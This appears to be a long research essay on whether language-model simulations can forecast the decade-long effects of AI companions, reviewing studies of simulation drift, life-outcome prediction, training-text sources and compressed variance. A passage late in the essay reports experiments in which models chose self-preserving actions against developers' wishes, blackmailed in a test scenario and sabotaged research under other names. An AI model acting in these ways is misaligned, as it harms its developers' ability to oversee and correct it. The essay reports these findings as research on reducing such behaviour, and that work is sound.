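Small errors add up when each simulated day builds on the last. Suppose a simulator has a one in a thousand chance each day of inventing something unrealistic and then treating it as part of the person's history. About 97% of 30-day simulations would avoid such an error, but only about 3% of ten-year simulations would. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the drift of long simulations to the growing number of directions a person's life could take.

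Simulated lives can also become repetitive. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people for 60 days. When a model wrote each new day from the full history, 73.5% of the actions were near-duplicates of others. Telling the model to avoid the errors already observed reduced this to only 62.8%. The paper's own system, which tracks each person's goals and knowledge and changes in the world around them, reduced it to 22.3%.

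In early runs, the characters also finished months of research in a few days, partly because the model kept choosing good outcomes. Asking it to consider setbacks didn't fix this, so Gong and colleagues had it write several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and picked one at random. In a later test without the random choice, the share of actions that didn't go as planned fell from 49% to 19%.

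The random choice makes the simulated life bumpier but not necessarily more accurate, because real setbacks don't occur at the rate produced by picking evenly among the outcomes a model happens to write. Gong and colleagues ran each system only once and measured whether the stories were coherent, not whether they resembled real lives. A coherence score can also mislead. When the team stopped characters from forming new goals, the characters soon had much less to do, yet their consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5.

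Computing costs are not the main obstacle to longer runs. Simulating ten people for seven days cost Gong and colleagues an estimated $6.83. At that rate, simulating them for ten years would cost about $3,600.

Records of real behaviour suggest that simulated people are too steady. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, followed 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou for three months. They measured how much each user's interests changed from one day to the next as

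1 − (topics present on both days ÷ topics present on either day).

Someone who watches cooking, football and news on Monday, then cooking, travel and cars on Tuesday, scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, because only one of the five subjects appears on both days. Real users averaged 0.63, compared with 0.17 for the characters in a well-known set of computer-generated conversations. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't quite fair because people skip between subjects more on a video app than in conversation. In tests of models from late 2025, giving them a longer user history didn't reliably improve their predictions of what the user would do next once the history passed about 32,000 tokens.

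The models also overpredicted how often users would like, share and buy things, and they were poor at playing dissatisfied customers. Over a simulated decade, a woman might therefore never get bored with her companion or leave it. Training may partly correct this. In *OmniSimulator* (2026), a small model trained to predict user behaviour was much less prone to overpredicting positive responses.

Even a single working day is hard to simulate accurately. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, filmed a shared office for 43 hours and simulated the five people who were there most. Giving the simulator statistics on what people did at different times, and what they tended to do next, brought the overall pattern of activities closest to reality. But adding these statistics also split the day into too many short episodes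 and made each person's days too similar.

Part of the problem may be that most simulators never revise a person's persona. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that people behave differently as employees, parents or friends, and that a fixed description doesn't specify which role is active. They cite a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in personality-related behaviour was within the same person rather than between people. Under two assumptions, they prove that a simulator with fixed personas cannot reproduce how a person's responses differ from those typical of their group, however detailed the persona.

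Much depends on those assumptions, because a model given both a rich persona and a description of the situation might be able to infer how this person would react. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether it can. Harry and Feng built a simulator that selects a role before each response, but in their tests both it and the fixed personas captured only a trace of what was specific to each person.

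A persona can also fade during a long conversation, which is a different problem from failing to develop. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that most research assumes, without checking, that simulation quality stays constant from turn to turn. A developer who sees the simulated woman change between year one and year five therefore has to check whether she has matured or the model has stopped following her description.

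Finally, models are poor at tracking how much time has passed. Mitchell and colleagues worry that language models may estimate time from the amount of text, which is unreliable because a novelist can cover ten years in a sentence or one evening in a chapter. In their example, a user mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation, but it is more worrying if it happens once a week for ten weeks, even though the number of words is similar.

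Telling the model how much time has passed may not be enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models' decisions about using tools matched people's sense of time. Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to the messages brought most models no closer to human choices, and the few that improved gained at most 4%. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) gave models dialogues with misleading timestamps to test whether they judged duration by the timestamps or by the length of the text. A developer could adapt this idea by describing one month with a companion in 5,000 words and ten years in 500. If the month changed the simulated person more than the decade did, the simulator would be responding to the length of the description rather than the time it covered.

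### Steinhardt's division of labour

Given these problems, it may be better not to simulate the long run at all. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the evaluation organisation Transluce, suggested this in the discussion of his post *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* (2026). He separates two questions:

- What does a given behaviour by an AI do to people's minds?
- How prone is a particular AI system to that behaviour?

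He would answer the first question using existing psychology, expert judgement and studies that follow real people over time. He would use simulations only for the second, and they could be short. Evaluators could then compare different models under the same conditions without access to millions of users. Long-term human studies would later test whether the two answers combine as expected.

For example, short simulations might show that a companion discourages its user from seeing friends in 2% of conversations. Over 3,000 evening conversations, the 25-year-old would hear about 60 such remarks. If a human study had measured how one remark affects people's social lives, a developer could multiply that effect by 60. The result would be right only if the sixtieth remark had the same effect as the first. Steinhardt's final check is needed because she might learn to ignore the remarks, or her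 friends might stop inviting her.

One reader of the post argued that a good simulator of how AI affects people would also be a good tool for manipulating them. Steinhardt replied that short simulations add little to this danger, because an unscrupulous company could already experiment on its own users. Another reader thought that few people would join a study that might expose them to delusion-inducing conversations. Steinhardt agreed that long-term effects probably require data from real people, and pointed to an experiment in which researchers paid a random group to stop using Facebook. Researchers could do the same with AI companions without exposing anyone to a new risk. However, this would measure the effect of stopping after years of use, which may differ from the effect of never having started.

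Steinhardt's approach requires much less of the simulator than simulating a decade does, and TSJ's results are easier to defend as answers to his second question than as forecasts about children. But the approach gives up the early answer that made simulation attractive. It also covers only behaviours that someone has thought to study, and it estimates average effects rather than what one woman will say at 35. Her later judgement may not be a sum of the effects of separate behaviours. She might, for example, forgive hundreds of flattering replies because the companion was there on the night her father died.

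Short simulations could also miss behaviour that appears only after a long shared history. TSJ tries to elicit this behaviour by inventing the history, but a developer could use a real one. With a long-term user's consent, the developer could load four years of her conversations into the companion's memory and simulate only the next evening.

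## How well do simulators predict lives that do have precedents?

Simulators can be tested on ordinary lives, because long-running surveys have recorded tens of thousands of them. A researcher can hide the later years of a record, have a model predict them and count the mistakes. Forecasts of a decade with an AI companion can't be checked this way, because no one has lived one yet. If models predict school, work and marriage poorly, a developer should expect larger errors for the 25-year-old and her companion.

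### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of this kind predates ChatGPT. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, and invited other researchers to predict how the families were doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the results. The 160 teams predicted six outcomes: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took job training. According to one prize-winning entry, *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018), teams had about 12,000 variables per household, from birth to age nine, and the true outcomes for 2,121 households to learn from.

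The usual score for such predictions is

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best entries scored only about 0.2 for several outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. They barely beat a regression that used four variables picked by an expert.

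*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, in case the six outcomes were an unlucky choice. Up to 15,160 models were trained for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected models did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression with a single variable was 0.01.

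The easiest outcomes to predict were mostly stable or physical, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). Even for height, a model given only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did as well as the winning model. The median R² was 0.01 for the teenagers' own answers and 0.09 for their carers' answers. This is discouraging for forecasts of people's later judgements, which only they can report, although adults' lives may be more stable than teenagers'.

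Researchers disagree about why the scores are so low. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists several possible reasons: theories of child development may be incomplete or wrong, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) investigates the question through interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. It distinguishes learning error, which arises when a model fails to find the best rule in limited data, from irreducible error, which would remain even with the best rule. A better model can reduce only learning error. For example, no model could use data that stop at age nine to predict a chance meeting at 12 that changes a child's life.

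### LifeSentence

Neither the Challenge nor its follow-up tested modern language models, which contain knowledge from outside the survey. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter base model, on life histories from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They used 52,485 people for training and held out another 13,121 for testing.

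LifeSentence receives each life as a written list of dated events. For example, a woman might start work as a nurse at 21, marry at 26 and have a child at 28. The list covers 20 types of event across education, work, family and health, and also gives yearly figures for income and life satisfaction. The researchers cut the list off at some point, and the model writes what comes next.

Event accuracy is the share of predictions that get the type of the next event right. Joint accuracy also requires the right age in whole years. If a woman's next event is marriage at 29, a prediction of marriage at 30 counts towards event accuracy but not joint accuracy. The table compares LifeSentence with the best of five conventional models on each measure.

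| Task and measure | LifeSentence | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Next event: right type | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Next event: right type and age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Next three events: right type | 46.2% | 43.7% |
| Next three events: right type and age | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| All remaining events: overlap in types (1 = identical) | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| All remaining events: overlap, counting repeats | 0.437 | 0.275 |
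| All remaining events: edits needed to match reality | 8.1 | 19.5 |

LifeSentence is only slightly better at predicting what will happen next than XGBoost, the next-best method on this task, which is based on decision trees. Its main advantage is in predicting when. When LifeSentence predicts the right event, it also gets the exact age right 57% of the time (35.3 ÷ 61.6), compared with 26% for XGBoost. The paper's abstract reports a threefold improvement in joint accuracy (getting both the event and the age right), but its results show a factor of about 2.4.

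Part of this advantage may come from the rival models' use of regression, which pulls their age predictions towards an average. If people with a certain history tend to marry at either 25 or 31, regression may predict 28, an age at which few of them marry. LifeSentence instead outputs an age to which it assigns a high probability, so it has a better chance of being exactly right.

All the models were least accurate for ages 20 to 30, when many events happen close together. LifeSentence's joint accuracy fell to roughly 25% in that range, which includes the 25-year-old. Divorce and death were hard for every model to predict. When LifeSentence had the type of event as input and predicted only the timing, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

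In the hardest test, the model had to write out all of a person's remaining events, which covered 23 years on average. The overlap score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of event types that appear in both the predicted and the real life by the number that appear in either. Suppose the model predicts a job change, marriage, a birth and retirement, while the real person has a job change, marriage, divorce, a diagnosis and retirement. Three types appear in both lists and six in at least one, so the score is 0.5. The score ignores order and timing, and counts three births the same as one. LifeSentence's score drops from 0.627 to 0.437 when repeats are counted.

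The last row gives the number of events that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the predicted sequence into the real one. Eight edits is far fewer than the rivals' predictions required, but some rivals produced long runs of repeated events. Eight is still a lot for these lives, which averaged about 17 events, including those before the cut-off.

Some features of the test made it easier than real forecasting. Liu and colleagues separated the training and test groups by person, not by date, so when LifeSentence predicts what a German will do after 1990, it has already trained on data from thousands of other Germans who lived through the 1990s. They also assigned retirement at 67 to anyone without a record of retiring early, so the model could get many retirement ages right by learning that rule. LifeSentence also produces a single future for each person, without estimating how likely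 it is.

LifeSentence forecasts events rather than opinions. In a separate task, it filled in people's life satisfaction from their events and reproduced the average drop after a medical diagnosis. But for that task it was given the whole sequence of events, whereas a forecaster would also have to predict the diagnosis.

### Would larger models do better?

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) tested forecasts of people's answers in Americans' Changing Lives, a panel survey that began in 1986. The model sees a person's earlier answers, including those to the target question, and predicts which of the available options that person chose in 2019. In one example, the model must predict how often someone phoned friends or relatives in 2019, given that they reported phoning two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, then once a day in 2001 and 2011.

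To find out whether larger models would help, they fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to the computing power (compute) used to train it:

log(loss) ≈ β · log(compute) + α.

Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the true answer. A model that gave it 40% has a loss of −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, and one that was certain of it has a loss of zero. The slope β is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. The law fitted well across 85 small models that differed only in size and amount of training, with compute explaining 88% of the variation in loss on this task.

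Accuracy rose much more slowly, because it depends only on whether the model's top choice is correct. Suppose the probability of the true answer rises from 20% to 40%, while a wrong answer stays at 45%. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92, but the model still picks the wrong answer.

To connect loss with accuracy, Ziems and colleagues tested 35 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The best, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65% of answers right with a loss of 0.9. They estimate that gaining another five percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, and that this would take over 1,000 times as much compute. If it took exactly 1,000 times, the gains would shrink like this:

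| Compute relative to Yi 1.5 34B | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.90 | 65% |
| 10× | 0.76 | about 67% |
| 100× | 0.64 | about 69% |
| 1,000× | 0.54 | about 70% |

They also estimate a ceiling of 77%, which deserves less weight. It appears to come from extending their straight-line fit of accuracy against loss to a loss of zero. But a model with zero loss would assign a probability of 100% to the right answer every time and so score 100%, which means the relationship can't stay linear down to zero loss. The thousandfold estimate is also rough, because it extends the scaling law to millions of times the compute of the largest model in the controlled series. Ziems and colleagues advise treating such figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

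Ziems and colleagues also don't report how accurate it would have been to repeat each person's answer from 2011. Weather forecasters compare their models with a similar baseline, called persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today. Repeating the 2011 answers would often be right for habits such as churchgoing, so the 65% doesn't show whether the models predicted a good deal of change or almost none.

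They tested only base models, all well behind the best of late 2026, and they note that reasoning models or models with search tools might do better. They also found that most opinion and behaviour tasks should improve quickly with scale, at least for populations that appear often in English web text, but forecasting the same person years ahead was among the slower tasks to improve. Waiting for a larger model is therefore a poor bet for a developer. Even if a good enough model arrives in 2031, half of the 25-year-old's decade will already have passed, and the developer could ask her about those years directly.

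### How well does LifeMem capture changes of attitude?

LifeMem, which updates digital twins with real events from a British panel, comes closer to forecasting a change of mind. Wang and colleagues counted how often people moved from each answer to each other answer between consecutive survey waves, did the same for the twins, and measured the distance between the two patterns, with 0 meaning identical. They don't report how often a twin correctly predicted that the person it modeled would change an answer.

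The test used three language models. LifeMem's distances were 0.333, 0.340 and 0.306, compared with 0.389, 0.361 and 0.347 for twins with a fixed profile. These are improvements of 6% to 14%, though the smallest was not statistically significant. Putting a person's full history in the prompt gave results in between.

A simulator could score a perfect 0 on this measure and still be wrong about individuals. If ten people in a hundred switch from yes to no, and the twins of ten other people make the same switch, the patterns match exactly. The 50 questions are mostly about housing, work, income and family, so many of the changes are in people's circumstances rather than their attitudes. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a twin could predict that a particular woman will come to regret something.

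### What the recorded lives contribute

XGBoost learned only from the German panel, yet it predicted the right type of next event almost as often as LifeSentence, a language model that had also trained on a vast amount of other text. Most of the success on that measure therefore comes from the panel's thousands of recorded lives. It is harder to tell why LifeSentence predicts timing better, because Liu and colleagues don't compare it with Mistral before the extra training.

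Records of the individual also matter. When Wang and colleagues gave simulated twins events from other people's lives, the distance rose to 0.380, 0.392 and 0.347, no better overall than a fixed profile. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found that simulated respondents came closer to real answers about retirement when the prompt included about 175 of the person's other survey answers instead of demographics alone. All the answers came from one survey wave, so the study didn't test forecasting. Asking people about their plans may improve forecasts. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register did, largely because the survey asked whether people intended to have children.

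A developer could therefore collect the 25-year-old's history and plans, then use a panel to estimate her chances of changing jobs, marrying or falling ill by 35. But people in existing panels, as with any futures borrowed from similar lives, didn't have the companion. To estimate

P(marries by 35 | single at 25, ten years of daily conversations with a companion),

the developer needs some people who meet the whole condition, and there are none. A panel gives only the marriage rate for single 25-year-olds in general.

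Even the general rate may be out of date. Cantrell and colleagues warn that their scores are probably optimistic, because they trained and tested their models on children of the same generation, and patterns from one period may not hold in the next.

Because LifeSentence accepts ordinary text, the developer could add a line to the woman's history saying that at 25 she began talking to an AI companion every day. But no life in the German panel shows what happens after that, so any effect the model predicted would have to come from the general text Mistral was trained on.

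## What has a language model read about living with AI?

A simulator can't learn from recorded lives what ten years with an AI companion does to someone, so it has to rely on the rest of its training text. For models with recent knowledge cutoffs, that text probably includes a great deal of writing by companion users, but very little of it describes years of ordinary use. These accounts therefore only partly remove the common worry that the training text is mainly fiction and opinion pieces, and that a simulated 35-year-old will look back on her decade the way a screenwriter or columnist would.

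### Fiction, journalism and marketing

Stories about AI companions often involve a parting, because novelists and screenwriters need something to happen. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man going through a divorce falls in love with his operating system, which turns out to love hundreds of other users too and finally leaves. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a family buys a robot friend for a sick girl. The girl recovers, grows up and goes to college, and the robot ends up in a yard for discarded machines. Neither story is simply hostile to AI companionship. The robot narrates the novel, so readers never learn what the girl thinks of her childhood companion at 35, which a developer would want to know. Stories of this kind also tend to give the human partner, usually a man, trouble with human relationships.

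Journalists report unusual events, including psychiatric crises linked to chatbots. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 news articles about such crises. Of the 61 with complete data on severity, 35 reported a suicide, and only one relied on police or medical documents. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of 60 articles. The 71 articles covered 36 cases, so training data that included them all would repeat some cases several times. Because the researchers searched for words such as "suicide" and "psychosis", their figures don't show how negative press coverage is overall. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), an earlier analysis of 10,902 headlines about ChatGPT and AI, found more positive than negative coverage, though the most common words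 mostly concerned big technology companies.

Even a balanced article can give most of its space to the dramatic case. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* opens with the story of Mike, who was heartbroken when the app Soulmate closed in 2023 and he lost his companion, Anne. It quotes him several times. Much further down, it spends two sentences on a survey of 404 regular companion users, most of whom used the apps moderately. Only 15% logged on every day, and over 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

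Opinion columnists argue for a position, and most of them probably judge AI companions without having used one. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 65% of US adults had never tried such an app. The Next Web (2026), citing the Pew Research Center, reported that only 4% of Americans use chatbots for companionship.

Academics also warn about the long-term effects of chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, sort them into social and emotional, cognitive, epistemic and clinical risks. They mean this as an agenda for measurement, but a model could learn the list of risks without learning that researchers have measured few of them over several years.

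Company marketing is more positive. Firms that sell AI companions present them as caring and humanlike, and have little reason to describe customers who became dependent, grew bored or lost a companion when the service closed.

### What users write on forums

Users have written about AI companions on Reddit since 2017, but much more since about 2023. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) collected nearly 1.4 million posts from 60 Reddit forums, and kept about 1.2 million after removing those that were empty, very short or largely not in English. The median post in the smaller set they studied was 85 words long. If that length were typical, the 1.2 million posts would contain about 100 million words, as many as a thousand novels. Fiction therefore probably doesn't outweigh users' own writing in a model trained on those forums, though developers rarely publish enough about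 their training text to confirm this.

The smaller set consisted of 3,292 posts in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. Chang and colleagues gave each post one main subject:

| Main subject | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Technical problems and features | 31% |
| Platform rules, such as filters on sexual content | 26% |
| Risky or unwanted behaviour by the chatbot | 20% |
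| The user's own behaviour and its consequences | 17% |
| The intimate relationship itself | 6% |

The last figure understates how much affection the posts contain. One post by a man who called his Replika his wife, and said she had his heart, was counted as technical because he asked how to make her more lifelike. Still, people often seem to post because something has gone wrong. Over time, the discussion also moved from happy relationships towards rules, faults and real-world consequences. Lin notes that online text over-represents recent periods, so a model's training data may contain more of the later complaints than of the earlier enthusiasm.

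About 91% of the people who wrote these posts appeared in the set only once, so Chang and colleagues could not follow how individuals changed their minds. Their method may also have favoured dramatic posts, because they began their search with phrases typical of a relationship's start, intimacy, conflict or break-up, such as "just downloaded", "I can't live without" and "deleted her". Someone in an uneventful fourth year with a companion would have less reason to use such phrases, or to post at all.

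Posts on a different forum are much more positive. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. It found a clear net benefit to the user's life in 25.4% of the posts, net harm in 3.0%, and acknowledged emotional dependency in 9.5%. But the moderators aim to keep the forum supportive, members' votes help decide which posts rank highly, and people who have given up their companions have little reason to join. The researchers acknowledge this selection bias. The percentages are also rough, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model.

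How favorably a simulator portrays companionship could therefore depend on which forums and languages its developer included in the training data. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women writing on the forum Douban, found that about 10% of users stressed how private and controllable an AI relationship is. That privacy and control let them experiment away from the stigma of being single and from expectations about having children. A model trained mostly on English text might underrepresent these motives.

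Forum posts are influenced by fiction too. *Replika in the Metaverse* cites an analysis of Reddit discussions that found users projected "age-old fantasies and fears" about women and technology onto their chatbots. A model trained without any novels or film scripts would still learn some of their plots from forum posts.

These sources probably cover light users least. In the Verasight survey, 27% of adults had tried a companion app once or several times, compared with 8% who called themselves frequent users. If the 25-year-old settles into talking to her companion twice a week, the simulator will have few accounts of lives like hers to learn from.

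### Users' own reports and outsiders' expectations

If most commentary on AI companions comes from people who don't have one, it matters whether their expectations match what users report. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika and 135 non-users. Users rated how their relationship with the chatbot had affected three parts of their lives, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. Non-users read a description of the app and imagined having such a relationship.

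| Effect on | Users' average | Non-users' average |
|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |

When the participants described such relationships in their own words, 82% of users were purely positive, compared with 25% of non-users.

The gap doesn't prove that the non-users were wrong. The researchers recruited users through a Replika forum, which would have missed many people who had tried the app and left. Guingrich and Graziano also suggest that non-users may have more human relationships to lose, so they could be right about themselves. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, many users also had a low opinion of AI companionship in general while liking their own.

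A developer could put the same three questions to simulated Replika users. Average answers near 5.2 would match what forum members said, while answers near 3.9 would suggest that the simulator was reproducing outsiders' expectations rather than what users report. A new, unpublished survey would be a better test because the model may have been trained on the 2023 results.

### Can stories and commentary change a model's answers?

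Experiments show that the text about AI in a language model's training data can affect the model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. It then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as securing its own survival against its developers' wishes.

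A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a second model, trained after researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, which made up 9.3% of the main training text. When they instead added invented documents about AIs behaving well, the rate was 9%, even though these documents made up only about 1% of the text. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, adding them lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

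Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, obtained a similar result at Anthropic. They trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, stories alone reduced misbehaviour, even though they weren't written to match the test.

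These experiments tested only how AI characters behave. They make it plausible that fiction and commentary also shape what a simulated user thinks of living with an AI, but they don't show how strongly. Tice and colleagues' filter removed fiction, journalism and research together, so their result can't show which mattered most.

The experiments also suggest that developers should not try to correct the simulation with invented stories. If a developer thought the simulated 35-year-old was too gloomy and added thousands of stories about contented companion users to the training data, the 35-year-old would probably become more cheerful. Her answer would be no more accurate, because the stories would contain only what their author already believed.

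### Testing where a verdict comes from

In the easiest test, the developer describes the woman's ten years with an AI companion, asks the simulator for her verdict, then changes "AI companion" to "pen pal" and asks again. Repeating this with a pet or a therapist would show whether the model gives worse verdicts only for AI or for any substitute for ordinary friendship.

The substitutes differ from a companion in ways that matter, however. A pen pal can visit, a dog can't discuss her job, and a therapist has professional duties. People might reasonably judge ten years with each of them differently, so a gap between two simulated verdicts isn't necessarily a mistake. The developer needs to compare it with the gap among real people:

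excess penalty = (real AI verdict − real pen-pal verdict) − (simulated AI verdict − simulated pen-pal verdict).

Suppose that after a year, real people in otherwise similar circumstances rate an AI companion at 4.6 out of 7 and a pen pal at 5.1, while the simulator predicts 3.5 and 5.0. The real gap is −0.5 and the simulated gap is −1.5, so the simulator rates the AI companion one point too low relative to the pen pal. Researchers could calculate this error for one year of companionship, but not yet for ten.

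Swapping the AI for a pen pal can also make the story implausible, since few pen pals reply within seconds at three in the morning. The developer can instead write the history without saying who or what sends the replies and reveal it only in the last line, so that nothing else changes. If the woman sounds grateful before that line and regretful after it, the developer knows that the label caused the change, although real people might also react to such a revelation.

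Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI it was playing. It behaved much better under the name Claude than under randomly chosen names. The researchers think that under another name, the model partly loses the character it learned in safety training and acts more like the AIs in its earlier training text.

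Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to separate the effect of the text from that of post-training. Developers reward assistants for responsible answers, and many would consider it responsible to encourage human friendships. The Theater-Stage-Judge simulation, for instance, scored companions partly on whether they did so. A model trained to do well on such tests might express the same opinion when it plays a character. It might have the simulated woman say she wishes she had seen more of her friends because a good assistant would say something similar. The result with the name suggests that the opposite could also happen, with the model expressing the approved opinions less when it plays someone else.

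Running the substitution on both versions would show which effect is stronger. With invented ratings, the results might look like this:

| Model | Pen pal | AI companion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Post-trained | 5.2 | 3.4 | −1.8 |

Here the base model already rates the AI companion a point lower, which must come from its training text, and post-training widens the gap by another 0.8. The base model's answer could depend on how the prompt opens, though, so the developer should try beginning the woman's account as a forum post, as a newspaper interview and as a chapter of a novel. If she is happy in the first, troubled in the second and abandoned in the third, the model is following each genre's conventions instead of forecasting her opinion.

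The most direct test is to remove one kind of text and retrain the model, but this also takes the most computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. To apply their method to companions, researchers could train one model without fiction about AI, another without journalism and a third without forums, then ask each for verdicts on the same questions. Adding text late in training instead would take less computing. Tice and colleagues found that documents added only in the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the improvement. But a model small enough to retrain repeatedly might simulate a 35-year-old too poorly for its verdicts to be informative.

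Post-training may not remove what these tests find. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on examples of good behaviour.

### Can a model work it out from friendship, loneliness and habit?

A defender of simulators could reply that a model can predict an experience its training text doesn't contain. Few people had written about losing an AI companion before 2023, but a model trained on accounts of bereavement, break-ups and discontinued products could have predicted that Mike would grieve. A decade with an AI companion might likewise be a new combination of familiar experiences.

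AlphaGalileo's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones* describes interviews with 17 people in romantic relationships with AI. Some began as casual conversation and developed into intimacy, dependence or something like a break-up. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI celebrate anniversaries and buy wedding rings.

The survey by Guingrich and Graziano also suggests that people can predict part of the pattern without having the experience. Users who saw their chatbot as more humanlike reported more social benefit (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), and non-users expected almost the same link (0.50). Non-users differed from users mainly in how beneficial they thought a relationship with a chatbot would be overall. A simulator reasoning by analogy might therefore predict who will benefit more than others, but not whether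 most people will be glad they had the experience. The correlations could also be similar because people who like the idea of a humanlike chatbot rate everything about it highly.

Analogy should work better when the outcome depends on familiar parts of the experience, such as comfort after a bad day or annoyance at a companion that forgets things, than when it depends on what is new. Users interviewed for *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had human qualities such as sentience, and they described benefits that human relationships don't offer. A companion's personality can also change overnight when a company releases an update, which doesn't usually happen with a friend. Coping with updates and loss was the theme of 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied. It is even harder to infer from friendship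 what people in 2036 will think of someone who spent her twenties with an AI companion.

An accurate simulation also depends on using the right analogy. Guingrich and Graziano compare AI companions with pets and diaries, which can both benefit people. Mitchell and colleagues compare chatbots with satellite navigation, which can weaken people's sense of direction, and with recommendation algorithms that encourage addictive use. The best comparison may depend on the user. In a trial described by Scientific American, people who saw their companion as a tool used it like a search engine, and those who saw it as an extension of their own mind used it like a journal. Only those who saw it as a separate being seemed to form anything like a friendship.

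A developer could ask the simulator for three separate forecasts, treating the companion as a friend, a diary and a habit. If the simulated 35-year-old is glad of her decade with the companion in all three, the choice of analogy matters less. If she is glad of it in the friend forecast but regrets it in the habit forecast, the developer first needs to find out how the real woman uses her companion and whether that changes over the years.

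## Why do simulated people differ less from one another than real people do?

A simulator could get users' average rating right and still be wrong about how much they disagree. Suppose 35-year-olds rate their decade with an AI companion at 5 out of 7 on average. Nearly all of them may be mildly pleased, or most may be delighted while a large minority regrets it. Simulated respondents tend to show the first pattern whether or not it is true, because they usually differ less from one another than real people do. This tendency, called variance compression, also makes it harder to estimate how many users are badly harmed.

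In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate how warmly each one felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters, but the individual ratings varied less than real people's did.

### How much of the spread goes missing

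*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) is the largest test that uses people's judgements of their own lives. It uses World Values Survey answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, who rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Powdthavee gave six language models a profile of each person, made from their other answers except those about happiness, and asked for the person's life satisfaction rating.

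Powdthavee measured spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Within income groups, it averaged 2.168 for real people. For the six models, it ranged from 0.864 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 1.642 (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of them produced less than half the real spread.

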